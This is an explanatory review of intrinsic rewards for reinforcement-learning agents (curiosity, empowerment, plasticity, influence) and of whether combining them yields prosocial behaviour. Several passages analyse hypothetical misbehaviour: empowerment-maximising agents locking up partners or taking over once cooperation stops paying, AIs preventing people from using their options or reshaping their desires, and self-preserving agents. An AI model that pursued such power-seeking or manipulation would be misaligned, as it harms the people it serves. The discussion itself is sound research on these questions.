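The agent-to-world term is the mutual information in the definition of empowerment, without the maximum over ways of choosing actions. The world-to-agent term is the number of bits the new state adds to what the previous state and action already reveal about the agent's next action. Each flow equals the current step's term plus the expected flow from the next step onwards. Total ordinary reward has the same structure, so a standard reinforcement learner can maximise either flow by using its term as the reward.

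The world-to-agent term is an odd measure of curiosity, though, because it measures how much the world affects what the agent does rather than how much the agent learns. Suppose a coin lands in front of an agent at every step, and the agent turns left on heads and right on tails. One bit flows from the world to the agent each time, although the agent learns nothing about coins. If the agent always turned left, no information would flow, even if it were building an excellent model of its surroundings.

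Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this quantity the agent's plasticity, which equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period cannot exceed a limit set by the length of the period and the number of possible observations and actions. An agent therefore cannot maximise both at once, though it could alternate between them.

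They illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The more control the mouse has over a light, the less information it can get by watching the light.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, built agents that maximise the world-to-agent term directly. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity per step, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. Its policy was to take a different action in each state. They also tried a grid with two rooms, one where the agent could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random cell. The agent headed for the random room, so maximising this term directly amounts to a drive towards noise.

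The term is also zero in a deterministic world, because the current state and action fully determine the next state, so seeing the next state adds nothing. Abel and colleagues prove this for every agent in every deterministic environment. Magrans de Abril and Kanai used a deterministic test world, so the reward their curious agent collected came from errors in the models they used to approximate this flow, not from the flow itself.

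### Two rewards from one forward model

Mutual information is symmetric, so Magrans de Abril and Kanai could turn the world-to-agent term round and ask how much the next action reveals about the next state. They then replaced uncertainty with prediction error. Alongside an ordinary forward model, *f*, they trained an extended model, *k*, which makes the same prediction but also gets the action the agent will take once it is in the next state. The curiosity reward is

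IG_α = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖ − α ‖sₜ₊₁ − k(sₜ, aₜ, aₜ₊₁)‖

The next action can help because the agent chooses it after seeing where it ended up. If the agent usually turns left after passing through a door and right after bumping into the wall, a left turn suggests that it got through.

With α = 0, the reward is ordinary prediction error. With α = 1, it is the improvement that comes from knowing the next action. Magrans de Abril and Kanai call the second part a "homeostatic" drive because it draws the agent towards what it knows, although it does not regulate an internal variable such as energy. They describe the whole reward as favouring places that are difficult for *f* but familiar to *k*. Some invented errors show how much this depends on α:

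| Place | Error of *f* | Error of *k* | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 1 | Reward, α = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −18 |
| Partly learned | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Fully learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |

At α = 1 the partly learned place comes out on top, as intended. At α = 7 the agent does best where it has nothing left to learn. Whenever α is above 1 and the two models are equally good, the reward falls as the error rises, which is the opposite of curiosity. (They also rescale the reward by its average and spread, but this does not change the ranking.)

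The empowerment reward uses the same forward model:

R_emp = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖s̄ − f(sₜ, aᵢ)‖ − ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, π(sₜ))‖

The agent samples N random actions aᵢ, predicts where each would lead, and measures how far these predictions lie from their average s̄. From this spread it subtracts the forward model's error for the action its policy π takes. The reward is high when different actions lead to very different places and the chosen action has a predictable result.

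Suppose an agent can move 10 units in each of four directions and its model is perfect. In the open, every predicted position is 10 units from their average, so the reward is 10. In a corner, where two of the moves leave the agent in place, the reward drops to about 5.7.

This takes much less computation than true empowerment, because the agent doesn't have to search for the best way of choosing actions. But it measures distance, whereas empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes. Two possible positions 20 units apart give a reward of 10, the same as the four positions in the open, even though they offer one bit of choice instead of two.

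The forward model's error raises the curiosity reward and lowers the empowerment reward. If an agent added the two rewards with equal weight and α = 0, the error would cancel out, as in the television example, leaving a reward for having spread-out options.

### The three-room experiment

Magrans de Abril and Kanai tested the curiosity reward in a square world, 40 units wide, with three rooms connected by doors. The agent received its exact position, could move up to 10 units along each axis per step, and stayed in place if it hit a wall. Each episode began at a random position and lasted 10 steps, and half of the agent's actions were random. The researchers tried every whole number from 0 to 7 for α, with three runs of 150,000 episodes for each value. They then measured the forward model's mean squared error on 10 million random moves not used in its training.

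The model became more accurate as α rose, and was most accurate at α = 7, where the agent tended to stay near the doors. The doors are the hardest parts of this world to predict, because a small change in a move decides whether the agent gets through. It's not obvious from the formula why α = 7, which penalises error strongly, would send the agent there.

Random movement did better still:

| How the agent explored | Error of the forward model |
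|---|---|
| Curiosity with α = 7, half of actions random | 0.87 |
| Entirely random actions | 0.67 |
| Curiosity with α = 7, 90% of actions random | 0.55 |

They consider the comparison with random movement unfair, since an agent that starts each episode somewhere new can cover the whole world just by wandering. The setup in the last row does beat random movement, but they report no run with 90% random actions and α = 0. Without that run, we can't tell whether the familiarity term made the difference or whether any mild curiosity would have had the same effect.

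In a second test, without the helpful starting positions, every episode began in the bottom room, and the agent had to pass through two doors to reach the top room. An agent moving at random got there only 145 times in 150,000 episodes. The curious agents got there far more often at every value of α, including 0, so the result is better evidence for curiosity in general than for the new term.

Finally, Magrans de Abril and Kanai took the forward model that the curious agent had trained (with α = 7 and 90% random actions), stopped training it, and used it to compute the empowerment reward for a second agent. This agent learned to stay close to the doors, which they attributed to the larger number of options there.

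The two agents shared a model, but neither pursued both drives. The experiment shows that data gathered out of curiosity can be good enough for computing empowerment. It doesn't show that such data is better than any other, because the researchers did not repeat the test with a model trained on random movement. They left the problem of balancing the two drives in one agent for later work, in which they hoped to have a separate controller adjust the weights.

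### One agent with both drives

Mantiuk and colleagues did give single agents both drives, and they knew of no earlier work that had combined empowerment with a drive for knowledge in one reward. They compared five rewards:

- **Novelty:** −log of the share of the agent's experience spent in that state.
- **Information gain:** how much the agent's model changes, or expects to change, because of what it observes.
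- **Empowerment:** one-step empowerment, as defined earlier.
- **Sum:** information gain plus empowerment.
- **Product:** information gain times empowerment.

The world was a grid with walls, lava and ice. Lava killed the agent and ended the episode, and ice made it slip in unpredictable directions. The agent started in a corner and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. There, an icy shortcut and a longer, safer path both led to a large open area.

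The simplest agents were tabular, meaning they kept a table of how often each action had led from each state to each other state. Mantiuk and colleagues ran them five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps per run. The agent rewarded only for information gain discovered the most states, but it kept going onto the ice to learn its dynamics and often slid into lava. The agent rewarded only for empowerment never died, because it never left the area where it started. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, kept off slippery ground once it had recognised it, and discovered more states per death than the agent rewarded only for information gain.

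Empowerment therefore made the curious agent safer, but the agent discovered somewhat less. Nobody had specified that death was bad. A dead agent has no options and a slipping agent has little control, so an empowerment drive leads agents to avoid both dying and slipping.

Simply adding the two drives is easier to defend here than in most combinations, because information gain and empowerment are both amounts of information. But information gain shrinks as the agent learns while empowerment doesn't, so the sum should eventually become empowerment alone, and the agent should settle in the most controllable place it has found. A run of 10,000 steps may be too short to show this.

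They then repeated the comparison over a million steps with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own compressed description of the world from images. The empowered agent now explored its whole starting room but still failed to get past the bottleneck. Combining the drives still helped, but less than before.

In a further test, Dreamer agents practised with only intrinsic rewards in four kinds of world, which were either deterministic or random and either harmless or harmful. They then received an ordinary task reward for reaching goals in new worlds of the same kind. Of the 20 average scores, one for each reward in each kind of world, 15 lay between about 0.70 and 0.88 and five between −0.39 and −0.22. Novelty and information gain did best in deterministic worlds, and empowerment in random ones. Mantiuk and colleagues report that the combinations generally did at least as well as the best single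 drive. Most scores were close together, however, so the differences were often small.

The agents' behaviour during practice explains more than their scores do. In deterministic worlds, the empowered agent settled in an area far from walls and lava. In random worlds, moving objects kept getting in its way, so it had to keep roaming to preserve its options. The agent with information gain did roughly the reverse. In the harmless random world, it watched the randomly moving walls and hardly ever visited the goal. Dreamer's version of information gain compares what the agent expected the current state to be with what it turned out to be, so the agent keeps earning reward from randomly moving walls, as with the die.

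The novelty agent had the least varied experience. Dreamer's internal description of the world kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar surroundings still counted as new.

### Drives in sequence, or merged into one

Some researchers use curiosity early in training to make empowerment easier to estimate. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) describes simulated robots that learn to lift objects and put them in place. A neural network estimates empowerment, but its estimates are poor until it has trained on enough examples of what the robot can do. A novelty reward at the start of training leads the robot to produce these examples. The system learned better than other intrinsic exploration methods when the task reward was rare.

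*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the opposite order. Its agent first learns which parts of its environment affect which others, then uses an empowerment drive to collect data that improves this causal model. It gets a curiosity bonus only when it turns to a task, for going where the causal model predicts less accurately than a model that ignores causes. Too large a bonus made the agent explore too widely. Without the bonus, it did worse at its tasks, earning about as much reward as CDL, an earlier causal method with no empowerment drive. Much of the gain in reward on these tasks therefore seems to have come from curiosity, although empowerment may still have improved the causal model.

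In *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2021) instead merged the drives into a single reward, which avoids the problem of weights. Their agent gets this reward for improving its estimate of its own empowerment, so it is curious specifically about what it can control. In small grid worlds, it was still interested in the whole space but concentrated on areas where it seemed to have influence and avoided noise and traps.

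It's less clear that an agent needs both drives when it also has a task. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, gave one agent a form of curiosity and another a reward inspired by empowerment. Both agents benefited to a similar extent, but the study did not test an agent with both drives. Empowerment did much better here than in the lava world, where it kept the agent near its starting point. A task reward, even a rare one, may be enough to get an empowered agent to explore farther.

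### Failures that the pair cannot correct

The experiments support two of the proposed corrections in small worlds. Empowerment can keep a curious agent away from noise, and curiosity can get an empowered agent to leave its starting area. None of the experiments tested whether empowerment keeps an agent usefully occupied after it has learned everything. Testing this would require much longer runs in a world with a limited amount to discover, and a measure of what the agent does after discovering it all.

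Combining drives cannot help where both lead the agent to the same mistake. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct such a case. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection mode immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play mode doesn't show the answer, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with a digit the agent can control and a random colour.

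The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing about the machine, but it still gets a surprise reward from the random colours. It also gets one bit of empowerment from the digits at every other step, while inspection mode gives it none after the start. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor below 1, the policies with the highest total surprise are exactly those that skip the inspection, and that the same is true for empowerment. An agent that maximises any weighted sum of the two therefore also skips it.

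They also prove a more encouraging result about curiosity. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some chance of being the real one, an undiscounted reward for information about which world is real always favours the more informative policy. As with the television, choosing the right measure of curiosity helps more than adding empowerment.

Belikov doubts that any reward based on information can prevent camping by itself, and proposes changing the environment instead. In his proposal, every action uses energy, and an agent low on energy moves weakly and erratically. Its empowerment then falls because it can no longer predict the results of its actions. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long enough period would have to leave its toy now and then to find food, even though food earns it no reward. He plans to test this with predators and prey in a world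 that also contains a controllable toy and a noisy television. He will measure how much time agents spend on the toy and how well they maintain their energy. He has not yet reported any results.

Other agents might have a similar effect. They move things, compete for resources and change their behaviour as they learn, which makes it harder for an agent to keep control of one small area. But Belikov notes that this doesn't work if the other agents are submissive or easy to predict, or if the agents settle into separate territories, each with its own toy.

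## Why mixed drives might, or might not, make agents prosocial

Neither curiosity nor empowerment refers to anyone else's welfare, and adding the two rewards together doesn't change that. Anyone who expects agents with these drives to help each other needs to explain why helping would serve the drives, or what else the agents would need to do so.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

The general hypothesis is a claim about a comparison. Take several groups of agents in the same environment, and let P be how often they do something that costs them and benefits others, such as cleaning the river in Cleanup. Then the hypothesis is that, at the end of training,

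P(several drives) > P(task reward only) and P(several drives) > P(best single drive)

Without the second condition, one drive alone might have caused the effect, rather than the mix. The timing matters because a drive could increase P early in training and then lose its effect.

The most ambitious version, which we call the emergence claim, is that self-regarding drives produce prosocial behaviour by themselves. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) come closest to this view in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They argue that agents that have to keep themselves alive, and that try to keep their options open over a long period, can come to care for others. They describe this as possible and don't claim that it would happen in every such agent.

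The discovery claim, which is more modest, is that intrinsic drives help agents find forms of cooperation that the task already rewards but that they would rarely find by trial and error. *CuriousTogether* (2026) suggests that in groups of language models, agents curious about each other would ask about preferences and cultural norms, and so coordinate better and misunderstand each other less. But better coordination is not necessarily prosocial.

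According to the coupling claim, the drives lead to prosocial behaviour only when the agent also has an other-regarding drive. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, and Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's social drives could inform the design of safe AI, both think altruism needs more than an agent's drive for its own empowerment, but they disagree about how much more.

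### Curiosity about costly acts

In Cleanup, an agent rewarded only for apples has little reason to clean the river because the benefits come late. Wang and colleagues call this an intertemporal social dilemma. A curious agent might go to the river because it is unfamiliar, clean it to see what happens, and eventually learn that apples grow faster afterwards.

But learning how the river works doesn't give an agent a reason to clean it. A selfish agent that understands the river perfectly will still prefer to leave the cleaning to others. Curiosity might even help it discover that it gets more reward by free-riding. The claim that curiosity helps agents discover cooperation is much more plausible where each agent is better off cooperating. If a door takes two agents to open and there is food for both behind it, they only need to find out what the door does.

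An agent that cleans only out of curiosity will also stop once the river becomes familiar.

### Other agents as sources of novelty

Other agents might hold a curious agent's interest for longer than a river does. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) tested whether surprise alone would draw two agents to each other. The agents move along a circle, and each senses only whether it is touching something. This can be the other agent, a stationary object, or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a fixed distance. Both agents feel a contact only when they touch each other.

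Each agent has a small neural network that predicts, with confidence p, whether it will touch something at the next step. The curiosity reward is 1 − p if the prediction is right and pⁿ if it is wrong, so a confident prediction that fails earns the most. Across five runs, the agents strongly preferred each other early in training, but this preference soon disappeared. Partners were a good source of surprise, but so was almost anything else, because the predictor always had some weakness that agents could exploit by repeatedly crossing a motionless object.

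This fits Byrnes's view that a curious agent needs a separate drive to pay attention to people. Otherwise, he thinks, it could spend its time studying the colours of pebbles, or running Rule 110, a simple procedure that generates endlessly complicated patterns, in its head. Cannell thinks a good intrinsic drive would lead an agent to people without a separate one, because much of the agent's ability to control the future depends on them. The experiment supports Byrnes on curiosity, but it didn't test empowerment.

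The agents did come to prefer each other when Fernando and colleagues rewarded them for influencing their partner and for being influenced by it. These rewards also helped in a task where one agent gained a point for every step its partner spent in the correct half of the circle and lost a point for every step in the wrong half. The partner earned nothing from the task and didn't cooperate without the intrinsic reward. When that reward was added, the first agent could lead its partner to the correct half by interacting with it there. Removing the reward for being influenced made performance worse.

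The partner's behaviour clearly benefited the other agent. But the partner gave up no task reward and earned intrinsic reward from the interaction, so this looks more like a trade than a sacrifice. The intrinsic reward also depended on how the two agents responded to each other, so the behaviour is poor evidence for what curiosity alone would do.

### Other agents as sources of options

Other agents can also increase an agent's empowerment. In an example from Belikov, two agents take turns sending messages. Suppose one can choose among eight messages and its partner has a different, predictable reply to each. The first agent then controls which of eight replies it sees, which gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If the roles alternate, both can get this reward indefinitely without saying anything useful. But if replying uses energy, an agent may stop replying, which reduces the other's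 empowerment.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports that empowerment can also produce characteristic patterns of organisation in two agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock. These patterns show coordination, but they don't show that any agent gave something up for another.

### From self-preservation to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues explain in more detail how an agent's drive to keep its own options open could lead it to promote other agents' welfare. They start with an agent that is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its body or its ability to choose actions. It can also die, so it has to stay alive to keep its options open.

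Such an agent also has to predict what others will do, because they can expand or limit its future options. If it depends on them, keeping them alive and able to act protects its own options. A final argument is that the agent's boundary between itself and the world is not fixed. If it treats whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as an extension of itself, a dependable partner may become part of the self it tries to preserve.

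One objection is that an agent can also protect its own options by taking options away from others, since a rival that cannot move cannot interfere. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that this often brings a short-term gain but harms the agent's long-term prospects. In a world with many irreversible dangers, an agent that has weakened everyone around it has fewer ways to recover when something goes wrong.

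Suppose two agents share four on/off switches, and a single action can set every switch an agent controls. Each switch then gives the agent that controls it one bit of empowerment. If the agents divide the switches equally, each has 2 bits. If one agent locks the other up, it has 4 bits and the other has none. An agent that maximises its own empowerment will therefore lock its partner up.

Cooperation becomes the better choice if there is also a room with six more switches, behind a door that stays open only while both agents are free to operate it. Dividing all ten switches equally gives each agent 5 bits, while locking up the partner still gives only 4. But if the door stays open permanently once the two have opened it, an agent can cooperate first, then lock up its partner and control all ten switches. The reply works only while the agents still need each other and neither can gain more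 by taking over.

This is a serious limitation for agents of unequal ability, since the stronger one may soon stop needing the weaker. Belikov also warns that agents that each maximise their own empowerment do not automatically maximise the group's. They may compete, dominate each other or stop communicating. He notes that complex multicellular life may have taken billions of years to appear after the first cells, and that it needed mechanisms to limit conflict between cells. If the comparison holds, agents need more than communication and self-interest to cooperate.

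Christov-Moore and colleagues cite two findings in support of their proposal. The first involves a pet and an agent that maximises the variety of its own future actions and states. When the agent's representation included the pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move more, even though it had no explicit goal of helping. But the pet's states then counted towards the variety the agent was maximising, which made its drive depend on another's state. The finding therefore supports the coupling claim better than the emergence claim.

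The other finding is that agents required to keep their own internal states near a healthy level cared for a partner only when the partner's need entered their own drive. Being able to observe the need was not enough. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* makes the same distinction between observing a partner's internal state and sharing it. The finding counts against the idea that agents will come to care about others once they understand them well enough.

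Giving an agent a drive to help others doesn't protect everyone. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an assistant trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's empowerment. This happened in 27–96% of their generated environments, depending on the conditions.

### Reusing a model of oneself

Cannell's proposal connects self-regarding and other-regarding drives differently. Agents with very different goals tend to need many of the same things first, such as knowledge, resources and continued existence. An AI that doesn't know what a person ultimately wants could therefore help by increasing that person's empowerment.

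Cannell argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design. Each would have a model that predicts what will happen to itself and to others, and a component that estimates empowerment from those predictions. The selfish AI would apply that component to its own predicted future, and the altruistic AI to someone else's. Cannell also expects an agent to base its models of others on its model of itself, since it has much more evidence about itself. An agent that has learned that its own death would end all its options could infer that a person's death would end all of theirs.

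An agent can use such a model to exploit people as well as to help them. A chess program, for example, tries to win by predicting its opponent's moves with the same knowledge it uses to choose its own. Cannell does not think that reuse alone produces care. He thinks an AI that maximises only its own empowerment would be dangerous because it would be indifferent to us. In his plan, an agent would use selfish empowerment early in training to learn about the world, then gradually switch to valuing people's empowerment.

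To make the switch, a designer has to find the agent's learned concept of another person's interests and connect it to the agent's reward. Cannell suggests a method he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. A simple built-in detector responds to rough signs of something, such as facial expressions and tones of voice that reveal distress. The learned concept that becomes active at the same times probably represents the same thing more accurately, so the system connects the reward to it. He also suggests using interpretability tools, which examine what a neural network has learned, to find the concept directly.

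Byrnes finds the general approach plausible but expects the built-in part to be much harder. He guesses that human social behaviour might depend on about 30 innate reactions, whereas Cannell may expect about five. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI could invent a better solar cell without any of them. He also points to people with psychopathic traits, who may understand honour very well but feel no motivation to act honourably. If he is right, a general drive to learn and a good model of other people could produce a capable agent with no interest in anyone's welfare.

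Cannell accepts that altruism depends partly on innate machinery, and that this machinery may be more fragile than curiosity or empowerment. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much innate machinery there is. For example, Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because their parents' beliefs affect what the children can do, while Byrnes thinks the desire for status is partly innate and cites evidence that it is heritable. Even if Cannell is right, learning to control its parents' beliefs doesn't necessarily teach a child to be kind.

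Cannell watched a young dog and a young cat develop a game in which the dog chased the cat and pinned it down. He explains the chase by empowerment, since the cat loses its options when the dog catches it. But neither animal bit with full force, and he thinks this restraint probably needs a separate explanation, something like empathy.

Byrnes also doubts that people would want an AI to maximise their empowerment. Suppose an AI prepares 10,000 possible futures and chooses one according to how many times a person blinks in the next hour. If each future corresponded to a different number of blinks, the person would have about 13.3 bits of control. But a person who doesn't know about the arrangement has no control in any ordinary sense. Cannell replies that a proper measure would consider all the actions a person could take and the options that each future leaves open. That would rule out some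 silly cases, but it wouldn't by itself require the person to understand the choices.

Byrnes also objects that people want power partly so that they can use it. An AI that always aims to give people more options later may try to stop them from ever using those options. Cannell suggests having the AI maximise human empowerment at a particular date and ignore what people do with it afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid this problem, but he still worries that the AI might change people's desires to make them more powerful. An agent that gives others more options therefore does not always benefit them.

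### A public-goods example

The three claims are easier to compare with an example in which four agents share a river. An agent that cleans it gives up 1 point, and each of the four, including the cleaner, gains 0.6. The cleaner's net loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the other three gain 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 between them. If everyone cleans, each agent ends with 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4, but an agent that leaves the cleaning to the other three gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The game is therefore a social dilemma.

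Suppose an agent also gets an intrinsic bonus β for cleaning. It will clean if

−0.4 + β > 0

so the bonus must exceed 0.4. If the bonus comes from novelty and equals 1/√n for the nth cleaning, it is 0.41 the sixth time and 0.38 the seventh. The agent cleans six times and stops. It has learned what cleaning does, but cleaning still loses it 0.4 points.

A combination of self-regarding drives can do a little better. If curiosity adds 0.3 and empowerment adds 0.2, the agent cleans, although neither drive would be enough alone. But if only the empowerment bonus is permanent, the agent stops cleaning when the curiosity bonus falls to 0.2. An empowerment bonus above 0.4 would keep the agent cleaning indefinitely, but there is no general reason to expect one that large. Cleaning might even reduce the agent's empowerment by taking it away from an orchard where it has more options.

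Now give the agent no bonus but let it count other agents' gains with a weight w. It cleans if

−0.4 + 1.8w > 0

so w must exceed 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22. The agent can value others' points at less than a quarter of its own and still clean. This doesn't wear off as the river becomes familiar, provided that training doesn't reduce the weight.

From outside, an agent with a permanent bonus of 0.5 and an agent with a weight of 0.3 look the same in a group of four, because both clean. Changing the size of the group separates them. The table gives each agent's total reward from cleaning, including the bonus or the weighted gains of others:

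| Number of agents sharing the river | Bonus of 0.5 | Weight of 0.3 on others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The agent with the bonus cleans even when nobody else benefits, while the other agent cleans only when enough others benefit. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar model, in which agents weigh their own welfare against that of others. They find that placing agents in different groups makes it possible to tell altruism apart from other intrinsic rewards.

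Curiosity could also be useful in this example. An agent with w = 0.3 won't clean if it has never discovered that cleaning helps anyone. Curiosity can lead it to try cleaning, and its concern for the others can keep it cleaning after the curiosity fades. This is the strongest case for mixing drives here, and it supports the coupling claim.

The discovery claim would be right if the benefit to each agent were greater than 1, since each agent would then gain more from cleaning than it gave up and would only need to find that out. The emergence claim is in effect that something similar happens in the long run, because a healthy group is worth more to each agent than the immediate points suggest. In that case the agents would benefit each other without making a sacrifice.

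The calculation assumes that benefits arrive immediately. Concern for others helps less when benefits are delayed and the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 20 steps, the cleaner's loss rises to about 0.51, and w must exceed about 0.35. With a delay of 100 steps, w must exceed about 1.18, so the agent would have to value others' points more than its own.

Repetition could make cleaning worthwhile for completely selfish agents. Suppose all four clean in every round, but if anyone fails to, the others stop permanently. An agent that keeps cleaning gets 1.4 per round, and one that stops gets 1.8 once and then nothing. With a discount factor γ per round, it does at least as well by continuing if

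1.4 / (1 − γ) ≥ 1.8

which holds when γ is at least about 0.22. At γ = 0.99, cooperation would be easy to sustain, so the discovery claim could apply after all. But the agents would first have to learn this pattern of conditional cooperation, and selfish learners often fail to do so.

Reputation could have a similar effect. An agent has a selfish reason to clean if being known as a cleaner gets it better treatment later, worth more than 0.4 points. Punishment could also give it a selfish reason. With Cleanup's 50-point penalty, an agent with even a 1% chance of being hit for not cleaning loses 0.5 points on average, more than the 0.4 it gains by not cleaning. But each agent would rather leave punishing to others, as it would with cleaning.

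## Curiosity combined with influence over other agents

Curiosity can lead an agent to discover that cooperation brings more reward, but it gives the agent no particular reason to affect what others do. A drive for influence provides that reason. Researchers have tested each drive separately in groups of agents, and a few have combined them.

### Curiosity alone in groups

In *Curiosity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2019) added curiosity to agents in four simple games where dots move on a flat surface. In the first game, a speaker that can't move has to signal to a listener which of three landmarks to go to. In the second, three agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The other two games have opponents. In one, two agents try to reach a landmark without revealing to an adversary which one they want. In the other, three chasers hunt a faster agent.

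Schäfer combined two learning methods, independent Q-learning and MADDPG, with three kinds of curiosity, based on observation counts, prediction error and random network distillation. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In MADDPG, each agent acts on its own observations, but its value estimates during training use every agent's observations and actions. Each setup had three runs of 25,000 short episodes.

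| Version of the games | Effect of curiosity on MADDPG | Effect on independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Slightly worse in three of four games | Very little |
| Agents see only what is near them | No reliable help | No reliable help |
| Task reward arrives once per episode | Much better in most games | Very little |

In the chase, the fourth of the original games, MADDPG's rewards became steadier with two kinds of curiosity. This happened mainly because the chasers failed to learn to hunt, so the other agent escaped more often. The steadier rewards are therefore not good evidence of improvement.

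When the task reward arrived only once per episode, MADDPG agents without curiosity stood still or wandered in every game. Agents with curiosity learned sensible behaviour in most games but still did worse than agents that got a task reward at every step. Count-based curiosity worked best, probably because its reward faded quickly and stopped interfering with the task.

Schäfer also tried joint curiosity, in which one model learns from all the agents' observations and every agent gets the same bonus. This made training with MADDPG steadier. But an agent that does nothing gets the same bonus as the agent that makes a discovery, so agents could leave the exploring to others.

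These results support the claim that curiosity helps groups when the task reward is rare. They concern coordination, because none of the games requires an agent to give up reward for a teammate.

### Curiosity that takes account of other agents

Other agents can distract a curious agent, as television static does, but it can also learn how a task works from their behaviour. Pan, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Wonder Wins Ways*, proposed a curiosity reward designed to filter out the distraction and keep the useful information. In their method, CERMIC, each agent has a module that maps the other agents it has noticed, with their estimated states and relative positions. A neural network condenses this map into a summary of what the others seem to be trying to do.

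The module also learns a compressed code, X, for the agent's current state and action. Training aims to

maximise I(X; S′) − α I(X; S, A)

The first part rewards a code that predicts the next state, S′. The second penalises a code that carries too much detail about the current state and action. The summary of other agents adjusts the second part to filter out behaviour that is pure noise. The summary is unreliable early in training, so it has little effect until it fits better with earlier summaries and with the task reward.

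The curiosity reward for a step is

r_int = √ D_KL( p(Θ | past data and this step) ‖ p(Θ | past data) )

Θ stands for the module's parameters. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The agent therefore earns most from steps that would change the module most. (This is too hard to compute exactly, so Pan and colleagues approximate it by how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve.)

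CERMIC had the best or joint best score on 12 of 15 tasks. Its gains were especially large in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that includes Cleanup. The table compares three versions of MAPPO, a learning method for groups:

| Agents | Cleanup | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Repeated Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 74.2 | 4.93 | 8.44 |
| Curiosity that ignores others' intentions | 71.2 | 4.99 | 8.47 |
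| CERMIC | 78.3 | 6.74 | 10.03 |

Ordinary curiosity lowered the Cleanup score and hardly changed the other two. Filtering out noise seems to account for much of CERMIC's advantage. When Pan and colleagues removed the part of training that does this, the Cleanup score fell to 71.5, below that of agents with no curiosity. Removing the part that encourages good predictions lowered it only to 75.4.

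The higher score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is evidence of better exploration and coordination, but it doesn't show that curiosity makes agents less selfish. The game is a two-player social dilemma, but in the problem that Pan and colleagues set out, all agents receive the same extrinsic reward, which removes the conflict. Suppose two players get 3 points each if they both cooperate, while a player that betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. With separate rewards, a player gains 2 points by betraying a cooperator. If each player instead receives the pair's total, betrayal lowers its reward from 6 to 5, so even a selfish agent would cooperate once it had worked this out.

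### How the influence reward works

The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues pays an agent for changing what others do. For one agent, *k*, and one other agent, *j*, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the action that *k* chose, and find the probability of each action *j* might take in response.
2. Replace *k*'s action with others it could have chosen, and find *j*'s response to each.
3. Average all these responses, weighting each by how likely *k* was to choose the action that leads to it. This average describes how *j* would behave if it took no account of *k*'s choice.
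4. Reward *k* for the divergence between *j*'s response to the real action and the average response.

If there are more agents, *k* receives the sum over all of them:

cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

where p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average from step 3. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of cₖ and its task reward.

Suppose *k* can walk towards the orchard or stay where it is. If *k* walks, *j* heads for the orchard with probability 0.9. If *k* stays, *j* does so with probability 0.1. The influence reward then depends on what *k* usually does:

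| How often *k* walks | Reward for walking | Reward for staying | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% of the time | 0.04 bits | 1.79 bits | 0.21 bits |

In the second row, *j*'s average behaviour is already close to its response to walking, so another walk changes little. Staying is rare and has a large effect. If *j* ignored *k*, every reward in the table would be zero.

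The average reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. By changing how often it walks, *k* could get at most 0.53 bits, which is its one-step empowerment over *j*'s action. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe influence as a social form of empowerment. Influence is narrower than ordinary empowerment because it covers only other agents' actions, and it depends on how *k* actually behaves instead of how it could.

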